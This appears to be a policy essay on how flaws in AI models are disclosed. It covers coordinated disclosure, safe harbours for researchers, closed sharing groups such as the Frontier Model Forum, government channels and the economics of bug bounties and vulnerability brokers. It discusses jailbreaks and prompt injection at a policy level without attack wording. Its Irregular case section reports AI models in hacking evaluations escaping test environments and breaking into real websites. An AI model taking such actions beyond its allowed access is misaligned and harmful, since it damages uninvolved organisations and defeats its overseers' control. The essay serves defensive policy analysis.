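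An evaluator can give a developer advance notice without giving up control over what it publishes. SecureBio, a Forum member that tests models for biological risks, shows developers its reports before publication so that they can identify confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable results. SecureBio withholds hazardous biological information on its own judgement, after consulting outside experts where necessary. Transluce, however, acknowledges that when it gets privileged access to a system, a binding confidentiality agreement may prevent it from following its usual policy.

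### When the developer rejects the report

Coordinated disclosure depends on the developer being willing to receive the report. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 AI companies they studied had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Companies that have one can still declare a flaw out of scope, meaning they won't treat it as a valid report.

Their reasons vary in quality. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because preventing them completely might be impossible, and partly because, in its view, they affect only the user's own session. But jailbreaks can also harm people outside the conversation, such as the victim of a crime the model helped to plan. Other companies wanted evidence of a measurable effect on security, or complained that they could not reproduce the behaviour consistently. Both responses are fair if the finder has a chance to supply better evidence.

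The resulting gap is largest for harmful content. Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents in Piao and colleagues' sample, but only 5% of the companies accepted vulnerability reports about such problems. The 41% figure may be too high because the incident database relies on news coverage. Companies may also accept these reports elsewhere, since eight of them, including OpenAI, directed AI problems to a separate form or address. And a company may still handle problems that its policy doesn't cover. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had fixed a prompt-injection vulnerability even though its policy never mentioned AI.

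Cattell and colleagues would let the finder appeal to an independent panel. They argue that a developer should not be the only one to decide whether a flaw exists, particularly when nobody else has the data to check. The panel could examine the developer's confidential evidence without showing it to the finder, then reject a misleading report or officially recognise a valid one. Organisers tried a version of this at the DEF CON 32 security conference, where participants received model cards and submitted statistical evidence, and a panel settled disputes. The organisers and participants had agreed to the rules, so the event is weak evidence of how a company would respond to an unwelcome ruling.

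The developer would also still write the document that the panel judges it against. A company could exclude every report on prompt injection by stating that its model has no protection against it. This is honest towards customers who read the model card, but it doesn't make the model safer. Cattell and colleagues partly address this with a "common use" rule, which makes flaws reportable in a use the developer never listed if enough people use the model that way.

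Without such a panel, the finder's remaining option is to publish. Once a developer has refused to work on a flaw, the main reason for keeping it private is gone, so the finder can reasonably warn users. Jailbreaks that enable serious harm are the exception. For those, a coordinator may be able to get the developer to reconsider, and the finder can report the refusal without publishing the attack.

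### Legal threats and lost accounts

Researchers who report a flaw to a developer admit that they tested its product, perhaps against its rules. Longpre and Appel point out that terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which researchers often need to do. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reported that experts at a workshop with Stanford and MIT called for legal protection for independent evaluators.

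The usual remedy is a *safe harbour*, a promise not to act against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow the published rules. In CISA's sample wording, the company treats such research as authorised and "will not recommend or pursue legal action". Authorisation matters because anti-hacking laws generally punish access without permission. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company promises to make the authorisation known, but it cannot stop the lawsuit or bind a prosecutor.

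Longpre and Appel would put the burden of proof on the company, which could take legal action only if it had evidence that the researcher broke its rules. This protects careful researchers better than a vague promise to respect good faith, but the protection depends on what the rules allow. A company that bans all attempts to get around its safeguards could offer a seemingly generous safe harbour that covered almost no useful research on jailbreaks.

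Safe harbours are common only among companies whose disclosure policies mention AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues found them in 67% of those policies and 18% of the others. Many companies had no policy, so only about a fifth of the 264 companies in the study offered a safe harbour.

CISA's sample wording and Longpre and Appel's proposal both concern legal action, and neither expressly protects the researcher's account. This omission is more serious for hosted AI than for installed software, which a researcher can keep testing after a dispute with the vendor. A researcher who loses access to a hosted model can't continue the research or check the fix. Testing a jailbreak also looks much like misuse, so an automated system might suspend the researcher before anyone at the company has read the report. A safe harbour for AI should therefore cover suspensions and give researchers a way to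 get their accounts back.

Anonymous reporting offers some protection, but it makes it harder for the developer to ask questions or agree on a publication date. FLARE-AI made contact details optional for this reason. Its "policy violations" field became "potential policy violations" after people objected that the original label implied wrongdoing by the person reporting.

Some finders can also put pressure on developers by threatening to withhold advance notice. Transluce may give no notice to developers that lack a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that have a pattern of retaliating against researchers. A well-known organisation can make that threat credibly, but an individual finder has less protection and may do better to report through a coordinator than to approach a hostile company directly.

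### Flaws that several developers share

Coordinated disclosure is hardest when a flaw is transferable, because no single developer can fix it everywhere. The first developer to hear of it may repair its own model and leave its competitors exposed, since Longpre and colleagues found that recipients don't pass reports on by default.

Finders who contact every company themselves may not get the problem fixed. Piao and colleagues recount how Boucher and colleagues told several companies that hidden characters in a text could mislead their commercial language models. Boucher's team received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

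Many AI products also depend on another company's model, and the finder may be unable to tell whose it is. A flaw in a customer-service assistant could come from the assistant's own software or from the underlying model. Piao and colleagues recommend that the makers of such products either forward reports to the model's developer or disclose whose model they use. Their data suggest that forwarding would matter, since 48% of model providers had a disclosure programme that covered AI, compared with 17% of other AI companies.

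A coordinator is the natural choice for telling several companies about a shared flaw, but the more companies it tells, the harder the flaw is to keep secret. Some companies will finish their repairs before others, and the first visible change may reveal the flaw to attackers who watch for such changes. Waiting for the slowest company before publishing leaves the other companies' customers without an explanation, while publishing sooner exposes the slowest company's customers. A leak would do the most damage if it included the exact wording of a jailbreak.

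The coordinator can reduce the risk by giving different recipients different amounts of detail. Developers that have confirmed the flaw in their own models need examples of the attack to test a repair. The coordinator could first give companies that might be affected a description of the type of weakness and a way to test for it under supervision, and tell deployers only which permissions to restrict. These companies and deployers would respond more slowly, but they could still take precautions without dozens of organisations receiving a working attack.

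## The case for sharing within a closed group of defenders

A closed sharing group gives AI developers an agreed way to warn one another, which saves time for a finder who has to warn several of them about a shared flaw. Its members decide in advance what they will tell each other, what recipients may do with the information and how they will keep it secret. When one member discovers an attack, it warns the others, who can protect their own systems before the attack becomes public.

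The case for sharing within a closed group is strongest for jailbreaks that work on multiple models, because publishing them and telling only one developer both work badly. Members of a closed group can share the exact wording of an attack, which they need to test their safeguards. The case is weaker for prompt injection, because deployers can defend against it by restricting their agents but usually aren't members.

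Companies may also be more candid in private. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* suggests that AI companies' lawyers and press officers would rather let research on extreme risks go to competitors than to the public, because it is less likely to cause embarrassment.

### Why members hold back

Sharing a warning has drawbacks. Staff have to write up the attack, a recipient may leak it, and the warning may save a competitor from a failure that would have driven customers away.

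*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) uses an economic model to show that firms that share information can reach a given level of security for less money. But each firm does best if it uses the others' information and withholds its own, which economists call free riding. Firms that expect to learn from others also spend less on security themselves. Some of that saving is sensible, since two firms needn't pay to discover the same thing, but if everyone free rides, the industry spends too little.

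Suppose developers A and B each find one flaw a year that also affects the other's model. A warning saves its recipient $10 million in expected losses and costs its sender $3 million. The table shows each developer's yearly result in millions of dollars.

| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A gains 7, B gains 7 | A loses 3, B gains 10 |
| A keeps quiet | A gains 10, B loses 3 | Neither gains anything |

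A is $3 million better off keeping quiet whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both keep quiet for this reason, each gives up $7 million.

A lasting agreement can change the result. Suppose a developer that keeps quiet gets no more warnings afterwards. It gains $10 million once and then nothing, whereas a developer that keeps sharing gains $7 million every year the agreement lasts. If $p$ is the chance that the agreement survives from one year to the next, sharing is at least as good when

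$$\frac{7}{1-p} \geq 10$$

so $p$ must be at least 0.3. In general, $p$ must be at least the cost of sending a warning divided by the value of receiving one. If fear of lawsuits raised the cost from $3 million to $9 million, sharing would be worthwhile only if the agreement had at least a 90% chance of surviving each year.

This calculation optimistically assumes that members notice when somebody holds back. B may learn that A withheld a warning only if the flaw becomes public and A turns out to have fixed it months earlier.

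Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more hopeful about how sharing affects security spending. In their model, sharing information and investing in security technology are "strategic complements", meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile. They also found that sharing is more valuable when customers can easily switch between competing products, and that larger firms benefit more. Both findings suggest that the biggest AI developers have a lot to gain. But a large benefit to the industry doesn't give each company a reason to contribute, so they compared what firms do independently with what an ISAC would choose to maximize the firms' joint profit or social welfare.

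Both papers are about ordinary firms, and AI developers may have another reason to withhold vulnerability information. A developer that finds a transferable jailbreak can quietly fix its own model and then advertise it as safer than its competitors' models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The main closed group for sharing information about flaws in AI models is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that leading AI companies support. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as its director told Congress in June (Meserole, 2026).

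All the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three types of information that the agreement covers: vulnerabilities and other flaws, including jailbreaks; threats, such as the identity and methods of people trying to break into or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. Before the agreement, the Forum had tried less formal exchanges, such as helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

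Recipients may use the information only for certain safety and security purposes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. These limits make sharing less risky for the sender, because a competitor that learns about a weakness in the sender's model has agreed not to use the information for general product development. They also help with antitrust law, which can treat competitors exchanging sensitive information as collusion.

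Members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged information about security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks by February 2026, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used its information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data on requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

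This is evidence that competing AI companies will tell each other about some of their flaws. It is weak evidence of how much they share, since the Forum gave no figures in either update and described no attack that a warning had stopped. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders also can't tell whether a member that withholds information faces any penalty. In the two-developer example, such a penalty makes sharing worthwhile.

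The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies and is exploring exchanges with governments. But it doesn't want participation in a sharing group to trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then limit what they told each other. This concern is reasonable, but it also serves the interests of companies that would prefer not to report.

### Government channels, and two kinds of flaw

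The US government has also encouraged AI companies to share security information with it. In January 2025, CISA released a playbook for partners in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, through which it works with companies and foreign governments. The playbook explains how to voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, what protections apply, and what CISA does with the information.

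The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and proposed an AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry, and that it could help agencies warn businesses about AI-assisted phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in models. At that time the centre was still a draft memo with no launch date. CISA's Nick Andersen said in Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* that the government didn't want to duplicate the work of private groups. *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center's review of progress up to late August, does not list the centre among the results.

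Another arrangement has moved faster, but it covers a different kind of information. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to find and repair software vulnerabilities on a large scale, with voluntary help from AI companies and critical infrastructure operators (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*). In July the administration announced a coordination group to carry this out. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), AI developers and essential service providers will use the group to share vulnerabilities that AI systems have found in software and to avoid duplicating work.

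When an AI company's model finds a bug in a hospital's software, the software's maker has to write a patch and the hospital has to install it, so a useful group for sharing such bugs needs many members. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a flaw in the AI company's own product, and a few developers can do most of the repair work. Sending the jailbreak to hundreds of hospitals and power companies would give them a working attack that they could do almost nothing about.

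An AI company improves its reputation by finding other people's bugs but may damage it by admitting its own. The coordination group could therefore succeed without showing that AI companies are willing to disclose flaws in their own models.

### Whether AI needs its own centre

Shortly after the Action Plan appeared, IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, argued against founding a separate one for AI. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* pointed out that attackers use AI as one tool among many, and that nobody has created separate centres for phishing or customised malware. An ISAC is supposed to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which to deal with first, and a centre that covered only AI would see only some of those threats.

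IT-ISAC added that the government could already send any AI warnings it had through existing channels. Each industry's ISAC knows its members and can adapt the advice to them, and the ISACs exchange information through a national council. IT-ISAC also has forums for AI-related threats.

IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, but its argument is convincing for attacks that use AI. A bank facing AI-written phishing emails needs advice about phishing from people who understand banks. The argument is less convincing for flaws in models, because a bank's ISAC can tell members to restrict a vulnerable agent but can't retrain the model, and the developers who can may not be members. The Forum already brings six of those developers together. Connecting it to the existing ISACs would probably be more useful than building a new centre to do both jobs. The Forum could handle the details of attacks,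 and the ISACs could pass on advice for deployers.

### Legal protection for sharing

Companies' lawyers may object to sharing even when the engineers are willing. In the United States, the main law that reassures them is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or the federal government, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Inside Privacy notes that the law also exempts the information from public-records requests and limits the risk that sharing it will forfeit legal privilege, the right to keep certain legal communications confidential. Regulators may not use the shared data for enforcement, according to Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State in Alger (2026), *Cybersecurity Information Sharing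 Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*.

Congress passed the Act for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026, and in February extended it to 30 September 2026. The February extension applied retroactively from the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. The next stopgap funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

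A ten-year renewal has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, has blocked it. He wants the renewal to ban government pressure to restrict speech on social media. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused him of confusing the Act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. In early November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year extension into the annual defence bill. Of the House and Senate versions, only the House's contained one, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*.

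Practitioners disagree about how much damage the uncertainty has done. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs told Alger that some organisations stopped sharing entirely during the 2025 lapse. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change", though he thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from joining or expanding their efforts. Both may be right, since established members already have routines and trusted contacts, while a company deciding whether to join has to weigh legal costs against an arrangement that might last only months. In terms of the earlier example, short extensions raise the cost of sharing and lower $p$.

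The Act may also not cover everything AI companies want to share. Daniel thought its definitions could cover much of what AI needs, but wanted Congress to add others, for example for *distillation attacks*, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a competitor's model to copy its abilities. A method for getting past a model's safeguards looks reasonably close to a conventional cyber threat, but a finding that a model could help design a weapon is less similar, because it need not involve an attack. The Forum's own contract terms therefore matter even while the Act is in force.

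Meetings between companies and the government need separate legal cover. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let them meet without following the open-meeting rules that apply to most federal advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security closed that council in March 2025, and its planned replacement is the ANCHOR-CI council. Andersen said in February 2026 that the new framework, which CISA was still developing, would let the agency convene working groups on particular topics and would include infrastructure operators that had no clear place in the old one. He also said the old council had never focused explicitly on cybersecurity. Such a framework could allow a working group on AI flaws, but the group would mainly help companies and officials talk to each other. It wouldn't replace the Act's protection for companies that exchange information among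 themselves.

### The Irregular case

In the summer of 2026, four members of the Frontier Model Forum learned they had the same problem. Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers, had set up exercises in which models attacked fictional companies on a simulated network. The developers told the models they had no internet access, but some of the test machines were connected. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and models from several developers attacked the real site.

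This case is useful because competitors needed the same warning at the same time. However, the fault was in the test environment rather than in a model, so it was not a shared vulnerability like a transferable jailbreak.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a different test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searched its own test records, stopped its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents |
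| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular and contacted the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular told OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic published its findings |
| By 7 August | OpenAI and Meta had confirmed that they were affected |
| 18 September | News broke that Google was affected too |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) shows that the first notice went from a developer to the contractor. OpenAI dates Irregular's notice to 29 July. Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) reports that Irregular later confirmed that it had told the relevant developers in late July and that all four companies had disclosed the same issue.

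A direct channel between developers could have delivered the warning up to six days sooner. Anthropic stopped its tests on 23 July, and OpenAI heard from Irregular on the 29th. If Anthropic had alerted the other companies at once, they could have stopped similar tests that week. The benefit would probably have been small in this case, because Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the frequency of such incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Six days could matter a great deal if attackers were already using the flaw.

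All four companies had already signed the Forum's agreement, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention using it. Irregular was not a member, although it was the only company that worked with all four developers on these tests and could check every affected system. A sharing group for AI should therefore probably include the main testing contractors.

It is much less clear that a closed channel would have informed the public sooner. Irregular timed its report to follow its customers' statements, out of respect for their procedures. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early August the company declined to say whether other clients were affected. Google's involvement became public six weeks later. A group whose members all knew the facts could have agreed to publish together or become comfortable saying nothing.

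A joint statement would have helped readers understand the cause. As Constantin points out, four developers losing control of four models suggests a problem with the models, while one misconfigured test environment suggests a problem with a supplier. The companies' separate announcements made the first explanation look more likely. To issue a joint statement, the companies would still have had to settle some details, since Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic described three incidents in three different scenarios.

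No private channel would have helped before late July, because nobody involved knew about the problem. Anthropic's earliest incidents dated from April, but it found them only because OpenAI's public report about Hugging Face prompted it to search 141,006 test runs. If a closed group had kept such reports among its members, everyone else would have lacked the same reason to search.

The organisations whose systems the models broke into would not have belonged to a group of AI developers either. Anthropic reached two of the three its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Any sharing agreement therefore needs a rule for telling victims promptly. Irregular also wants companies to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as records of a model's actions, so that they don't have to negotiate during an emergency, especially since such records can contain stolen passwords.

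### Who is left out

The two-developer example helps explain why large companies may not want small ones in their group. If A finds five flaws a year and B finds one, A spends $15 million sending warnings and gets $10 million of protection in return. A loses $5 million by including B, even though B gains $47 million. B could make up the difference with a membership fee, but many small companies and academics could not afford one. Gal-Or and Ghose's finding about size weakens this conclusion. If A has so many customers that B's one warning saves it $20 million, A gains by including B.

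Secrecy is another reason to keep a group small. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of leaking a warning, independently of the others. The warning has an 89% chance of staying secret in a group of six, but only a 36% chance in a group of fifty. This is a good reason to limit who receives a working attack, but not to withhold advice on how to reduce the risk.

Small deployers lose most when a group shares nothing with outsiders, because they need advice on defending their systems even if they don't need the details of the attack. The Forum acknowledges that a badly designed scheme may fail to reach the people who most need the information because nobody is responsible for telling them.

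Developers of open-weight models may need the attack itself, since they have to test and correct their own models. Some belong to the US coordination group, although the government hasn't named them and the group exists to share software vulnerabilities. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers are outside the Forum, even though a transferable jailbreak may work on their models too. According to the Wilson Center, American companies led by Nvidia have formed their own Open Secure AI Alliance in response to Anthropic's opposition to open models. If companies divide into sharing groups according to their commercial interests, a warning shared in one group may not reach companies in another that have the same flaw.

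Academic researchers also find flaws, but their careers depend on publishing, so strict confidentiality agreements suit them badly. If they stay outside the group, they may spend months on an attack that members already know about, then publish it while members are still working on a fix. A group could reduce this risk by letting researchers ask whether members already know about a flaw and are working on it.

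Governments may also treat foreign defenders' access as a matter of national security. In June 2026, the US government temporarily restricted non-US access to one of Anthropic's models after the company's partners reported jailbreaks. The Wilson Center's account doesn't establish whether anyone warned foreign customers about the flaws. A German hospital that uses an American model faces the same attacks as one in Ohio, and national security is a weak reason to deny it advice on which permissions to switch off.

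A deadline like the one in coordinated disclosure would reduce the harm to those outside the group. Members would publish the type of flaw and the available protections by a fixed date, even if they never published the wording of the most dangerous jailbreaks. Outsiders would learn which models had been affected and could ask the models' developers for evidence that the flaw had been fixed.

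## The case for paying for vulnerability information

A closed group can share only the flaws that somebody has found, and finding them is skilled work. Company staff and academics earn a salary while they look. An independent finder who reports a flaw for free gives weeks of work to a business that profits from it. Supporters of payment argue that without it, independent finders will spend their time on something else or sell the flaws they find to the highest bidder.

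Payment might also change where people report the flaws they already find. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out that many people look for safety flaws in AI models and post them on Twitter for their own entertainment. They get only attention for this, so a fairly small reward might persuade some of them to report the flaws to the developer instead.

### The finder's choice

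Someone who finds a flaw can report it for a bounty, sell it to a broker (a firm that buys and resells vulnerability information) or publish it to build a reputation. The table uses invented figures to show a simple way to value each route.

| Route | Value to the finder | Example, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | $q(b+r)$ | 0.7 × (10,000 + 3,000) = 9,100 |
| Broker | $sP-d$ | 0.8 × 20,000 − 5,000 = 11,000 |
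| Publication | $R-l$ | 8,000 − 2,000 = 6,000 |

Here $b$ is the bounty, $r$ is the value of the developer's public thanks, and $q$ is the chance that the developer accepts the report. The broker offers a price $P$ and pays with probability $s$. The legal risk and guilt that come with the sale are represented by $d$. Publication brings a reputation worth $R$ and a legal risk that costs $l$.

This finder sells to the broker. The developer could get the report instead by raising its bounty to about $12,800. It could also keep the bounty at $10,000 and accept 90% of such reports, which would make reporting to the developer worth $11,700 to the finder. Either change brings the average payout to about $9,000 per report, so clear, consistently applied rules can be as effective as a larger bounty.

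The same calculation applies to whether researchers look for vulnerabilities at all. Suppose a search takes $5,000 worth of work and half of all searches find something. A researcher who would never deal with a broker can expect $4,550 per search from the original bounty, less than the work is worth, so they don't search. At a 90% acceptance rate, they can expect $5,850, so they do.

*Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017) notes that a seller who reveals too much about an exploit destroys its value, while buyers cannot judge one that the seller barely describes. The problem is worse for a jailbreak that fits in a paragraph, because describing it can give the buyer the whole jailbreak. Bounty programmes resolve this in the developer's favour by requiring the finder to hand over everything and then wait for a decision. Anthropic forbids finders to make payment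 a condition of disclosure. That rules out extortion, but it also stops an honest finder from bargaining, so finders must rely on the developer's record of paying fairly where they would otherwise rely on a contract.

Money may matter less than this suggests. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) cites an analysis by Sridhar and Ng of more than 3,800 programme-months on the bounty platform HackerOne. They found that higher bounties brought in few extra reports, and concluded that researchers are mainly motivated by things other than money. But the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that even lowering the reward drives away some highly skilled professionals. Both can be true, since the typical participant may be a hobbyist while the best researchers have well-paid alternatives.

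### When a broker buys the flaw

Paying people who find flaws doesn't determine who is told about them. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (2005), Kannan and Telang compared a broker, which pays finders and warns only its subscribers, with a public coordinator like CERT, which pays nothing and warns everybody. They concluded that an unregulated broker almost always leaves society worse off than a public coordinator does, because the broker can profit from leaking vulnerability information.

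Suppose 100 companies use a product that contains ten undiscovered flaws. If no defender hears of a flaw, attackers have a 10% chance of finding it, and an attack costs each unprotected company $10,000. A warning protects any company that receives it. The coordinator hears of two flaws because few people report for free. The broker pays for reports and hears of six, but only 40 companies subscribe.

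| Who receives the reports | Flaws reported | Companies warned | Expected losses from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free public coordinator | 2 | 100 | $800,000 |
| Broker that keeps the secret | 6 | 40 | $760,000 |
| Broker that leaks | 6 | 40 | $4,000,000 |
| Publicly funded buyer | 6 | 100 | $400,000 |

While a flaw stays secret, a warning removes a 10% chance of losing $10,000, so a company should pay at most $1,000 for it. Once the flaw leaks, an attack is certain, and the same warning is worth $10,000. The broker's warning becomes more valuable because the 60 companies outside are now ten times as likely to be attacked.

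A broker that cannot leak does better than the coordinator only if its payments attract enough extra reports to make up for the companies it doesn't warn. In this example, the broker does slightly better. If the coordinator had heard of three flaws instead of two, its total would have been $700,000 and it would have done better than the broker.

Kannan and Telang found that a publicly funded buyer always does better than the market. It can pay finders as much as a broker does, and it has no reason to keep the warning from anyone. Telang still thought the result relevant two decades later. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) cites brokers' incentive to leak as a reason to design bounties carefully.

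*International Vulnerability Purchase Program IVPP* proposes an extreme version of public buying, the systematic purchase of all vulnerabilities at or above black-market prices. It compares the cost with the losses cybercrime already causes its victims. One weakness is that criminals can raise their offers too. A guaranteed buyer would also attract reports of trivial flaws that no criminal would have wanted.

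The case for paying for vulnerability information depends heavily on the assumption that a warning protects its recipient. This assumption holds much better for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. A broker whose clients use the information only for defense therefore has little to sell them about jailbreaks, and the developer is the natural buyer.

0DIN, a programme run by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, is the nearest thing to a broker for AI flaws. It invites people to submit flaws in leading models, including OpenAI's and Google's, and its site has threat-feed dashboards behind a login. A business that buys flaws and supplies warnings to selected clients has the structure that worried Kannan and Telang, whatever its intentions. The sensible safeguard is a public rule on who is told about each flaw and when.

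### What happened in real markets

Brokering vulnerabilities had become a substantial business by 2013. *Private Software Flaw Sales Leave Dangerous Gaps in Security* (Lemos, 2013) reports that the two main programmes, run by iDefense and HP TippingPoint, had bought 2,392 vulnerabilities and passed them to the software's makers. It also cites an estimate that each private group with access to such information knew of an average of 58 flaws that the public did not.

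*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) examined two years of security alerts to find out whether such purchases helped. Attackers were just as likely to exploit a flaw that had passed through a market as any other, but they took longer to do so, and the total number of alerts was lower. A 2012 journal version, also based on two years of alerts, reported that market-based disclosure reduced both the risk of exploitation and the number of alerts.

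The two findings probably differ because likelihood and risk are different measures. Likelihood is the chance that attackers ever exploit a flaw. Risk, in studies of timing, usually means the rate at which exploitation begins among flaws that attackers haven't yet exploited. For example, attackers might exploit 30 of 100 flaws within two years in each of two groups, but typically start after three months in one group and after nine months in the other. The likelihood is then the same, but the risk during the first six months is much lower in the slower group. The 2012 version also treated exploitation as something that spreads from attacker to attacker, which emphasizes speed and reach.

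A delay helps defenders a lot if they use it to install patches. The result is also evidence that these brokers did not leak heavily, since leaks should have made attacks happen sooner. This evidence is not conclusive, because brokers choose which flaws to buy, and the ones they choose may be harder to exploit.

Allodi studied the criminal trade in exploits, and needed about six months to build an identity credible enough to enter a prominent Russian forum. The forum's records of prices and discussions from 2010 to 2017 contained 89 offers of exploits for 57 vulnerabilities, at prices from $150 to $8,000. Allodi judged these prices similar to or higher than those in legitimate bounty programmes.

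The forum mostly sold exploits for known flaws, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for the fear that a finder will sell to criminals. The advertisements in a sample of 50 posts named 35 exploits. Only one was for a flaw the public didn't know about, and nearly all the rest were working attacks on vulnerabilities that already had CVE numbers. The forum's administrators blocked a $3,000 sale because the exploit was about to become public. A bounty for a new flaw hardly competes with the trade in known ones, which depends on users who haven't patched.

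Price still seems to affect how many people are harmed. Exploits that were discussed more on the forum were more likely to appear in attacks recorded by the security company Symantec, and expensive exploits were less likely to spread. These are correlations, and popular products may simply attract both discussion and attacks. If the effect is real, anything that makes exploits more expensive for criminals helps, including bounties that draw skilled people away from the market. A jailbreak would be an odd thing to sell this way because the first buyer can copy it for free. Criminals who have a good one might earn more by charging for access to a jailbroken model, much as sellers on the forum rented out exploit kits by the week or month.

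### What a bounty does for the developer

Developers have reasons of their own to pay. Gal-Or and colleagues model a race in which $n$ researchers and $m$ attackers look for the same severe flaw and only the first to find it gains anything. The developer does best to offer a bounty of

$$p=\frac{1}{2}\left(L+\frac{c_w}{c_b}W-r\right)-\frac{(m+n)(m+n-1)\,c_w}{2mK}$$

where $L$ is the developer's loss from a breach, $W$ is the attacker's expected gain and $r$ is the researcher's gain in reputation. $K$ is the chance that a severe flaw remains when the product goes on sale, and $c_w$ and $c_b$ measure how costly searching is for researchers and attackers. The bounty should rise with the damage at stake and with what criminals can earn. An extra dollar's worth of recognition lets the developer cut the cash by 50 cents.

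In one example of how a bounty can profit the developer, two researchers and two attackers search for a severe flaw that has an even chance of remaining in the system. A breach would cost the developer $300,000 and earn the attacker $40,000, while a researcher who found the flaw would gain $20,000 worth of reputation. With both search costs set at 2 (in units of $10,000), the best bounty is $40,000. That bounty cuts the attackers' chance of finding the flaw first from 54% to 46%, and after paying bounties the developer is about $1,700 better off on average.

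Gal-Or and colleagues count a second benefit. Without a bounty programme, a researcher might publish the flaw without warning. Programme rules prevent this by paying only those who report privately. If surprise publication would cost the developer $60,000, these rules are worth another $13,750 in the same example, about eight times as much as winning the race.

So the developer may mainly be paying for control over timing, which can protect its users or only its own reputation. Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge that users may stay uninformed, and they aim to explain developers' profits rather than find the best policy for society. In their basic model, a developer with a bounty programme releases its product sooner, when more flaws remain, though they doubt that this necessarily happens in practice.

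### What AI companies pay for

Two-fifths of the 264 AI companies that Piao and colleagues studied offered money for vulnerability reports. Only 33 programmes published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty of these used the same scale as for ordinary vulnerabilities, nine generally paid more for AI flaws, and four paid less. But no reward for an AI flaw exceeded the top reward for an ordinary vulnerability.

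Whether a finder can earn anything depends heavily on how the company classifies the flaw. These are the numbers of policies that explicitly accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Accept | Exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model's design or weights) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
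| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | 1 | 6 |

Seven companies excluded flaws because they regarded them as normal model behaviour, and two, including OpenAI, argued that they could not directly fix such problems. Companies included model extraction more often, probably because they are themselves the victims. Google says in its policy that a model's weights are often sensitive intellectual property.

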